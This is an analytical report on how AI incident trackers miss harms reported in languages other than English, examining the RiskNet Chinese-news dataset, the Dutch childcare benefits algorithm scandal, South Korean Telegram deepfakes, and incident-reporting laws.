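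A short form helps, but the AI Incident Database stayed almost entirely in English after it opened to other languages. Submissions to the OECD will probably follow the same pattern if they depend on volunteers. The OECD's best chance of avoiding this is to use its contacts with governments. If national authorities sent in the cases they already know about, the OECD wouldn't have to rely on volunteers to find each article in a language such as Hungarian.

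Court rulings would instead help establish that an AI system caused the harm, since a judge may have examined evidence that no journalist could obtain. Mengesha and colleagues rate cases of algorithmic bias that go to court as only moderately likely to get into today's trackers, so using rulings should add some cases that are now missed. But the monitor would still miss cases where no victim can afford to sue, such as the credit-scoring model in their example. Rulings also tend to come long after the harm, so they would make the monitor more complete but not much faster.

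Regulators' decisions look more promising. A regulator can investigate without waiting for a wealthy victim and look for patterns across many complaints. That could bring in slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which, as Jiao and colleagues point out, rarely produce a single event for the press to report. But the OECD can add such decisions only "wherever they exist", so countries with active, well-funded regulators would gain the most records, and many of those countries already have good news coverage. The new sources could therefore widen the gap between countries while narrowing the one between languages.

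These decisions could also be used to check the news data. If a Spanish regulator ruled on 40 harmful uses of AI in one year, and 12 of them were already in the monitor from news reports, the monitor's recall for that kind of case would be 30%. The same calculation for Ireland or Australia would show whether recall is higher where the press publishes in English. Differences in what journalists choose to cover would still affect the comparison, but it would include incidents that never reached the feed, which the 90% score from the old English test did not.

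## RiskNet: AI incidents in Chinese-language news

Researchers could also find out what English-language trackers miss by collecting AI incidents from news in another language and then looking for each one in English. They could do this for Chinese with RiskNet, a dataset that a team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications published in June 2026. It groups about 265,000 news reports, about two thirds of them from Chinese-language sources, into 54,386 AI incidents. But the team doesn't report how many of the incidents are missing from English-language news, and that number can't be inferred from the share of reports that come from Chinese-language sources.

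### How the researchers built RiskNet

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines seven sources. Nearly all the AI risk reports in its dataset come from two of them, Common Crawl News (a public archive of online news) and China News (a commercial collection of 2.98 million articles that the researchers bought already filtered for negative news about AI). The others are a Chinese news archive for 2023 called OpenNewsArchive, trending topics from Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Douyin, about 800 articles from Chinese news portals, and the reports in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

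The articles then went through three steps:

1. Software picks out the main keywords of each article and keeps the article if at least one of them is on a list of more than 100 AI terms, including the names of models and products. About 2.3 million of the 674 million Common Crawl articles passed. The purchased collection and the two incident databases skipped this step.
2. A language model decides whether each remaining article describes a risk from AI, and extracts details such as the system, the people involved and the type of harm. An article counts as an event-level report only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. General discussions of AI risk go into a separate group.
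3. Matching software groups the event-level reports that describe the same incident.

In the third step, the software looks up, for each report, the 150 others with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar extracted details. A second model then estimates whether each pair describes the same incident. A report joins a group only if the model matches it with every report already there. A looser rule, which allowed reports to be linked through a chain of matches, put more than 260,000 reports in one group. Under the strict rule, the average incident has 4.87 reports, the largest has 151, and 16,197 incidents have only one.

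| Source | Period | Language, as listed | AI risk reports | Event-level reports | Share of event-level reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China News (purchased) | Oct. 2023–Dec. 2025 | Chinese | 369,000 | 177,000 | 66.9% |
| Common Crawl News | 2022–2025 | English | 390,000 | 80,200 | 30.3% |
| AI Incident Database | 2016–2025 | Mixed | 4,500 | 3,400 | 1.3% |
| AIAAIC | 2021–2025 | Mixed | 4,100 | 2,700 | 1.0% |
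| OpenNewsArchive | 2023 | Chinese | 7,900 | 1,400 | 0.5% |
| Trending topics and news portals | 2021–2025 | Chinese | 1,590 | None listed | – |

The two public databases together supply about 2% of the event-level reports. So automated collection can find far more reports than volunteers and editors do, at least when someone pays for a large news collection.

### Two thirds of the reports, not of the incidents

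The large Chinese share depends almost entirely on the purchased collection. Common Crawl supplied 390,000 AI risk reports and the Chinese sources supplied 378,000. The Chinese sources have a clear lead only after the language model separates events from general discussion. It classified 48% of the risk reports in the purchased collection as event-level, compared with 21% in Common Crawl and 18% in OpenNewsArchive. OpenNewsArchive is also Chinese but was not filtered for negative AI news, so the purchased collection's high rate probably comes from how the seller chose articles rather than how Chinese journalists write.

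Common Crawl and OpenNewsArchive make a fairer comparison because both went through the same keyword filter. Common Crawl yielded about 119 event-level reports per million articles and OpenNewsArchive about 159. The difference is modest and based on only 1,400 Chinese reports from a single year.

The two sources also cover different periods, but this makes the Chinese share look smaller. The purchased collection covers 27 months and Common Crawl covers 48. If the Common Crawl reports were spread evenly over time, about 45,000 would fall within the 27 months that both sources cover, and the purchased collection would supply 80% of the two sources' reports for that period instead of 69%. The real figure is probably between the two, since news about AI increased over these years.

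The "English" label on Common Crawl is also doubtful. According to *Infini-News* (2026), the archive from August 2016 to April 2026 has about 507 million English articles out of 1.36 billion. RiskNet's 674 million articles from four of those years therefore can't all be English, unless the count includes many duplicates or empty pages. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) found that 44% of the articles in a six-month sample were in English. The label may describe only the articles that passed the keyword filter, but some of the 80,200 event-level reports could be in Spanish or German, and a few could be in Chinese.

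More importantly, these are shares of reports, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of incidents by language. If the Chinese-language incidents had seven reports each and all the others had three, there would be about 54,000 incidents, very close to RiskNet's total, but only 47% of them would come from Chinese-language news. Other combinations would fit the total equally well.

The language of a report also doesn't establish where the incident happened. Chinese newspapers cover failures of American chatbots, and incidents in China can reach trackers that publish in English. In June 2026 the OECD monitor recorded a case in Shenzhen in which someone had used AI to make a video claiming that a drinks company's founder didn't drink his own product (OECD, *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage*, 2026). The company lost over 70 billion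 yuan in market value, and the police detained the person responsible. Foreign media can easily notice an incident that costs investors this much, so the case is weak evidence of whether smaller ones reach English-language trackers.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many incidents had reports in both languages, so readers can't tell from the published totals whether English-language news covered most of the Chinese-language incidents or hardly any of them. They warn that differences between sources can distort comparisons of countries and languages, and advise users to publish the mix of sources alongside any incident counts.

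### Validation against English-heavy records

The researchers tested the keyword filter on the 9,561 reports in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It kept 9,138 of them, a recall of 95.6%. But Jiao and colleagues note that both databases rely mainly on English-language reports, though a few contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation tools to search foreign-language news, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

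Both databases also contain only incidents that someone had already recognized as involving AI, so their reports usually mention AI. Agarwal and Nene note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database involve systems from American companies. A filter could recognize nearly all of these reports and still miss a Chinese article that blames "the platform" or names a little-known local product.

About 99% of RiskNet's event-level reports from Chinese-language sources come from the purchased collection, which never went through the filter, so the filter's recall doesn't affect them. Their coverage depends on how many relevant articles the seller left out, and the researchers give no figure for that.

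The language model's screening was better tested. Three people labeled 2,000 randomly chosen AI-related articles, and the model identified AI risk reports with a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 97.2%. It was weaker at recognizing event-level reports, with a recall of 76% on the 193 in another sample of 2,000. This should mostly affect obscure incidents. If errors are independent, an incident with one report has a 24% chance of being lost at this step, compared with less than 0.1% for an incident with five. The researchers don't break down either result by language.

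The matching software depends most heavily on the two public databases, which supplied both its training and test data. On 351 test incidents, it produced 476 groups, 36% too many. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout RiskNet, the 54,386 records would represent about 40,000 real incidents.

It could easily do worse when the reports are in different languages. In the test, it recognized 82% of the pairs that belonged together, but few of those pairs can have included a Chinese report. Under the strict grouping rule, a Chinese report about an incident that already has four English reports must match all four. If each match had an independent 80% chance, the Chinese report would join the group 41% of the time. At 60%, it would join only 13% of the time.

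When Chinese and English reports of the same incident aren't linked, the incident becomes two records. Anyone counting the records with only Chinese reports would then wrongly conclude that English-language news had missed it. A simple search of RiskNet for overlap would therefore probably exaggerate the gap in coverage between the two languages.

### How to measure the gap with these data

RiskNet is still a good starting point for a proper measurement. The team offers the full matched dataset to academic researchers on request. For the purchased articles it can share only the extracted details, identifiers and other metadata, so researchers would have to get the texts from the seller. They could then proceed as follows:

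1. Select incidents that happened in China between October 2023 and December 2025, when both main sources overlap. RiskNet's extracted details include the country.
2. Draw a random sample of about 400 incidents with at least one Chinese report, and have bilingual readers remove false and duplicate records. If 400 remain, the margin of error for any percentage is at most about five points.
3. Search for English reports of each incident, and not only in Common Crawl. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* found that Common Crawl had only 7% of GDELT's web domains, so an incident missing from one archive may well be in the other.
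4. Record the dates of the first Chinese and first English reports. The readers have to check these by hand, because a date in RiskNet can belong to a follow-up article or to the day a database added the report.
5. Look up each incident in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 120 of the 400 incidents had an English report, and that 12 of those 120, and no others, were in at least one of the trackers. A monitor that read only English could then have found at most 30% of the sample, but the trackers would have found only a tenth of the incidents available in English. If they added every Chinese source and still picked up one available incident in ten, they would record 40 incidents instead of 12 and still miss 360.

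A comparison with India could help separate the effect of language from that of editorial attention. The researchers could take incidents of similar severity that Indian newspapers reported in English and check how many appear in the trackers. If the trackers included just as small a share of these, the language of the Chinese reports would probably not be the main obstacle. The comparison would not reveal incidents that censors had kept out of the Chinese press.

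### Collections in other languages

Comparable collections in other languages are hard to find, and even studies that compare countries often use only English articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examined how coverage of AI risks varies between countries. It drew on GDELT, which has news in many languages, but used only English articles from a list of 1,064 English-language news domains. This makes articles easier to compare, but it can leave out most of the domestic press in a country where English isn't widely used.

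*AI 위험유형 및 사례분석* ("A Comprehensive Review on AI Risks and Cases"; 노, 유 and colleagues, 2024), a report for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, sorts cases by type of risk, such as malicious use and malfunction. It isn't a continuously updated database, so it can't serve as a reference list for measuring a monitor's recall.

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes a national database that would link regional ones under an independent ombudsman. Software would gather Indian incidents from news articles, legal documents, web alerts and the existing global databases, and companies and citizens would submit reports. Companies that develop or deploy high-risk public AI systems would have to report incidents, which could add cases that no newspaper had covered. The automated collection would have the same gaps as the global databases unless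 its news sources included publications in languages such as Hindi and Tamil.

African countries are underrepresented in both of the best-known AI incident trackers. In *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) calculates that they accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. The database's share may be higher because its team searches African news sources and fact-checking services, but the two trackers also define and group incidents differently.

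Most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and similar harms, which are relatively easy to discover. Iradukunda attributes the gap mainly to a lack of local monitoring. Trackers that rely on published reports can't record harms that never become public, so a Hausa or Amharic version of RiskNet would face the same limit. She also cites research showing that AI models tend to be less safe in languages with few digital resources, many of which are African. If so, some failures are most likely to happen in languages where trackers have the least chance of finding a report. She proposes funding the local researchers, journalists and civil society groups who could document such harms.

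## Two AI harms reported first in Dutch and Korean

Individual cases can show where reports of a harm stall between a local newspaper and an English-language record, which totals from RiskNet or the incident trackers can't. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring system helped select families for checks on childcare benefit fraud. In South Korea, people used Telegram groups to make and share sexual deepfakes (fake images or videos made with AI) of women they knew. Both harms became famous, which makes them easier to date than most but also unrepresentative. They can illustrate how delays arise, but not how often.

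### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare, and the state reimburses part of the cost. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of making fraudulent claims and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature could be enough to prompt an accusation. The authority also labelled some parents "intent / gross negligence", which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

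From 2013, and possibly earlier, the authorities used algorithms to build risk profiles and flag claims that looked fraudulent, according to Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021). The algorithms treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, and officials properly investigated few of the flagged families.

Software was only one cause of the scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) also lists harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and a failure to act when people raised the alarm. Some of the harm came before 2013. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay benefits going back to 2008.

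An anti-fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in April 2014 the authorities classified 317 of its clients as fraudsters, almost all of them dual citizens. As far as is known, officials made that decision about the group as a whole, without an algorithm. On 9 August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the tax authority for its treatment of 232 parents connected to the agency. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the case to wide attention in September 2018. A tracker that covered Dutch-language news at that time would probably have had no reason to record an AI incident.

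It's unclear when a Dutch outlet first named the algorithm. It was probably no later than February 2021, when Vice credited investigative reporting and parliamentary hearings with revealing the role of algorithms. Vice also said the Dutch Data Protection Authority had found them discriminatory "after years of denial". The government had resigned over the scandal on 15 January. EU Law Enforcement's *The Dutch benefits scandal* (2021), a legal blog post, says that even then few people paid attention to the tax authority's use of algorithms.

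The AI Incident Database records the scandal as Incident 101 (*インシデント 101* on its Japanese website). The record has six reports, all in English, and Vice's appears to be the earliest. Two of the six are about a different algorithm, which the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation. The record also contains some errors. Its English title refers to "tax fraud", although the authorities accused the families of benefit fraud, and it lists the tax authority as both a user and a victim of the system.

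A search of the OECD monitor found no record of the benefits scandal, though one may exist under an unexpected title. The OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) records a comparable Dutch case, in which software estimated how likely suspects and offenders were to reoffend. Errors in its formulas and data had affected legal decisions since 2018, but the record dates from 12 February 2026, after an official investigation. So the monitor can include a slow administrative harm in the Netherlands once investigators have identified the software as the cause.

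### Sexual deepfakes in South Korea

On 21 August 2024, reporters from the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh entered a Telegram channel with about 227,000 users. A bot asked them to upload a photograph of a woman they liked. They uploaded an AI-generated portrait, and within five seconds the bot produced a fake nude. Hankyoreh's *With a click, 220,000+ member Telegram room generates illegal deepfake porn* reports that the first two images were free and each additional one cost about 49 US cents in cryptocurrency. Users could earn credit by inviting friends. According to *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn*, Telegram also shares advertising revenue with the owners of channels that have more than 1,000 subscribers, which gives owners another reason to attract users.

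Korean journalists had known about such groups for years. In March 2021, The Asia Business Daily's *Overseas-Made 'Deepfake' Spreading Online... More Sophisticated 'Ji-in Neungyok' Scams* described Telegram rooms that shared deepfakes of female singers. In May 2024, news broke that graduates of Seoul National University had distributed deepfakes of at least 61 women.

A third case, at Inha University in Incheon, became public that August. A chat room with about 1,200 members had operated since 2020, and its members shared victims' phone numbers along with the images. Police said on Monday 19 August that they were looking for the person who ran it (Lee, *Police probe Telegram chat room sharing explicit photos of Inha University students*). The next day, the English-language Korea Herald mentioned "deepfake technology" in the first sentence of its report (Yoon, 2024, *Police probe online sex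 crime at Incheon university*), and The Asia Business Daily used "AI" in its headline, *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*.

The story then spread quickly. On 24 August, an anonymous X user posted about the chat rooms, and the post drew more than 18 million views in eleven days. Logically Facts' *A deluge of deepfakes prompts outrage in South Korea* reports that another user shared a map of deepfake cases on 26 August. The next day, President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a thorough investigation, according to Lee's *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn* (2024). By 28 August, English-language outlets abroad had picked up the story, including the Malaysian newspaper The Star in *South Korea vows tougher stance after outcry over sexual deepfakes* (2024). Police later told reporters they had detained 387 people over alleged deepfake crimes that year, more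 than 80% of them teenagers, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*.

The AI Incident Database records the whole wave as one incident, *Incident 777*. It has seven reports, six in English and one in Chinese, but none in Korean. The editors' notes mention a Telegram channel with 220,000 members, which is probably the one Hankyoreh tested. If so, Hankyoreh's reporting reached the database only through other outlets.

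The database's record also contains little about how the problem developed. In *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a Korean report on deepfake sex crimes in Gyeonggi Province, 백 and 박 (2025) describe a sequence that began at Seoul National University, continued at Inha University and then reached schools. The record starts at the end of August, when the sequence was already well advanced.

### The OECD monitor read about Korea in Chinese

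The OECD monitor has a separate record for the Seoul National University case, *Seoul University Deepfake Scandal* (2024). Its 29 articles are all in Chinese, from outlets in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Many headlines call the case a second "Nth Room", after a notorious South Korean sex crime scandal from 2019, so Chinese-language editors may have expected their readers to recognize the earlier scandal.

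The OECD's *South Korea Investigates Telegram Over Deepfake Sexual Crimes* (2024) has eight articles, again all in Chinese. Four come from the Chinese editions of the Korean news organizations Yonhap, JoongAng Ilbo and Hankyoreh. These two records show that the monitor's collection now includes articles in languages other than English. Korean articles may be in separate records, so these two don't prove that the collection lacks them.

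The Seoul record is dated 21 May 2024, the date of its earliest articles, but the monitor may not have detected the case that day. The monitor was still using its older, English-language method then, so the OECD may have added the record's Chinese articles, and perhaps the whole record, when it later reprocessed its old data.

Automated classification also wrongly labelled one of the 29 articles in this record as an AI incident. The article describes software that Seoul's city government uses to find and remove illegal images of children. The monitor's stated reason was that the software was "directly linked to harm prevention".

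The monitor covers the August wave in the OECD's *Deepfake Technology Sparks Privacy and Legal Concerns in South Korea* (2024), dated 29 August, which mentions more than 200 affected schools. The search found no record from that month about Inha University itself. The OECD's *Incheon Deepfake Porn Scandal Involving University Alumni* (2025) reports the arrest of 15 suspects in what appears to be the same case, but is dated 2 April 2025, 225 days after the first English reports.

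### How long the reports took

An incident date is when a harm happened or came to light, whereas a submission date is when someone sent a report to the tracker. The two can be years apart. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2024) lists 46 incidents that the AI Incident Database added in August and September 2024. One of them, a deepfake attack on the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, has an incident date of 20 April 2018. Anyone who used incident dates to judge the database's speed would think it had recorded the attack six years earlier than it did.

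The table gives the earliest dates that could be found. For South Korea, it follows the August wave.

| Step | Dutch benefits scandal | South Korean deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under way | 2013, when the algorithm was in use | 2020, when the Inha chat room opened |
| First local-language news report | September 2018 | About 19 August 2024; exact article not found |
| First report naming the algorithm or AI | Not found; probably by February 2021 | 20 August 2024 at the latest |
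| First English report | February 2021, naming the algorithm | 20 August 2024 in South Korea; 28 August abroad |
| Incident date in the AI Incident Database | 1 September 2018 | 28 August 2024 |
| Submission date in the AI Incident Database | Not found; probably February 2021 or later | Not found; probably September 2024 |
| Date of the OECD record | No record found | 29 August 2024 |
| Date the OECD created the record | No record found | Not found |

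The earliest English report of the Dutch scandal in the database came about 29 months after the first Dutch news reports. An English article that didn't mention the algorithm may well have appeared sooner. The Inha case took about a day to appear in English in South Korea and about nine days abroad.

The delay before a record appeared in the AI Incident Database is less certain. All the reports in the Dutch record date from 2021 or later, so editors probably added it at least 29 months after the first Dutch news reports. According to Atherton's list, they added the South Korean record by the end of September 2024. If editors number records in order, they added it no earlier than 2 September, because a record with a lower number describes an event on that day. The delay from the police statement would then be two to six weeks.

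The slow administrative harm took much longer to appear in English, but the size of the difference depends on when the South Korean case is taken to begin. The database recorded the problem about three and a half years after the March 2021 report on Telegram rooms, which is longer than the minimum delay for the Dutch scandal, and more than three months after the Seoul National University case in May 2024. A tracker that records a problem only once it becomes a national crisis can look fast if the delay is measured from the crisis instead of the earlier cases.

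The South Korean harm was also less sudden than it seemed in the news. The Inha chat room operated for about four years before the public heard of it, and the Dutch algorithm had been in use for about five years when the scandal broke. The two cases differed much more in how long the news then took to reach English-language readers.

### Language, secrecy and late recognition

Vice's article appeared about eight years after the Dutch authorities began using the algorithm. For more than five of those years, the scandal had not yet broken in the Dutch press, so even a monitor that read Dutch perfectly would have found almost nothing. Language could have caused at most the remaining 29 months of the delay, about a third of the total.

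Language probably accounted for less than those 29 months of delay, because some of them passed before the role of algorithms became clear even in Dutch. The number is unknown without the date of the first Dutch article that named the algorithms. Foreign editors' lack of interest seems to have mattered more than translation. Vice drew on Trouw's investigations and interviewed Dutch experts, which it could have done before the government's fall in January 2021 made the story bigger. Dutch wasn't difficult for monitoring software either, since BioCaster was automatically translating Dutch outbreak news as early as 2010.

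Official secrecy delayed the news for Dutch readers too. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in 2017 that its benefits department was acting unlawfully, but the public didn't learn of this until October 2020. A former employee who had handled parents' objections from 2014 to 2016 said he repeatedly told his supervisor that parents were being treated unfairly, and that nothing happened. These warnings were about unlawful and unfair decisions, so even if they had leaked at once, journalists might not have known that an algorithm was involved. Marlies van Eck, a researcher who had worked for the national benefits department, told Vice that such algorithms "remain invisible" even to experts who look for them.

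In South Korea, AI's involvement was clear from the start because the word "deepfake" names the technology. On 25 August, the Korean news site Digital Chosun ran a story headlined "Where is AI safety?". A day later, a human rights organization offered a partial English translation, *Experts urge stronger regulation of AI suppliers to combat deepfake sexual crimes* (Kim, 2024).

The longer delay was between the authorities learning of the abuse and the public hearing about it. One of the Inha victims had gone to the police in 2023. Her university requested an investigation in February 2024, and in March the police referred a man to prosecutors for redistributing the images. The police statement in August came at least seven months after her report. Investigators can have good reasons to keep quiet while they look for suspects, so this wasn't necessarily secrecy like that in the Dutch case,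 but it delays a news monitor in the same way.

The language barrier was low partly because several South Korean news organizations publish in English. An equally visible harm in a country without such outlets could easily take longer to reach an English-only monitor, so the one-day delay may not be typical of deepfakes.

Language may have mattered more inside the AI Incident Database than in the news. Until August 2022 the database accepted only English reports, so a Dutch volunteer who recognized the benefits scandal as an AI incident in 2020 couldn't have submitted an article from Trouw. The database dropped that rule two years before the South Korean wave began, but its record of the wave still has no reports in Korean. English articles were enough to create that record within weeks, so the lack of Korean reports left out local detail but caused little delay.

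### Would a legal duty to report have helped?

News monitors depend on someone telling a journalist. A law could instead require the organizations that build or use AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act contains two such duties, as Mengesha and colleagues explain:

- Article 73 covers high-risk systems. The companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them must report to national authorities.
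- Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Their providers must report to the EU's AI Office, but organizations that use the models don't have to.

The duty for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so Article 73 may have little practical effect yet. Neither duty applied when the two scandals broke.

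A system like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk today, because the act's list includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. But the tax authority would have had to report itself. It had ignored warnings from its own staff and, according to Amnesty International, obstructed legal and investigative procedures. An organization that doesn't believe it has harmed anyone, or doesn't want to admit it, is unlikely to report the harm promptly and accurately. The duty might still have helped by giving Palmen and her colleagues a specific legal obligation to cite, and by giving a regulator grounds to penalize the tax authority for not reporting.

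Even a prompt report might not have reached the trackers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the act doesn't require authorities to publish the reports or combine them across the EU. A Dutch regulator could have received a report in 2014 and investigated the tax authority without the public or regulators in other countries hearing about it. If national authorities keep reports in their own languages, the same language barrier could reappear between regulators. The act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, which further limits what gets reported.

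Such reporting duties would have been even less useful in South Korea. The people who ran the Telegram bots were anonymous criminals who took payment in cryptocurrency, and they were very unlikely to report themselves. The developer of the underlying image model might have had to report, but only if the law covered that model and the developer knew about the abuse.

Laws elsewhere are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI systems, but the law doesn't require the reports to be made public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar limits. Neither law would have covered the Dutch or South Korean case. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or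 encouraged organizations to report AI incidents.

For deepfakes, public agencies that help victims may be a better source than AI companies. Between 1 January and 25 August 2024, 781 deepfake victims, 288 of them minors, asked South Korea's agency for digital sex crimes for help. Most of them presumably did so before the issue became a national crisis. If the agency had published monthly totals, a monitor could have followed them with very little translation and without waiting for newspaper coverage.
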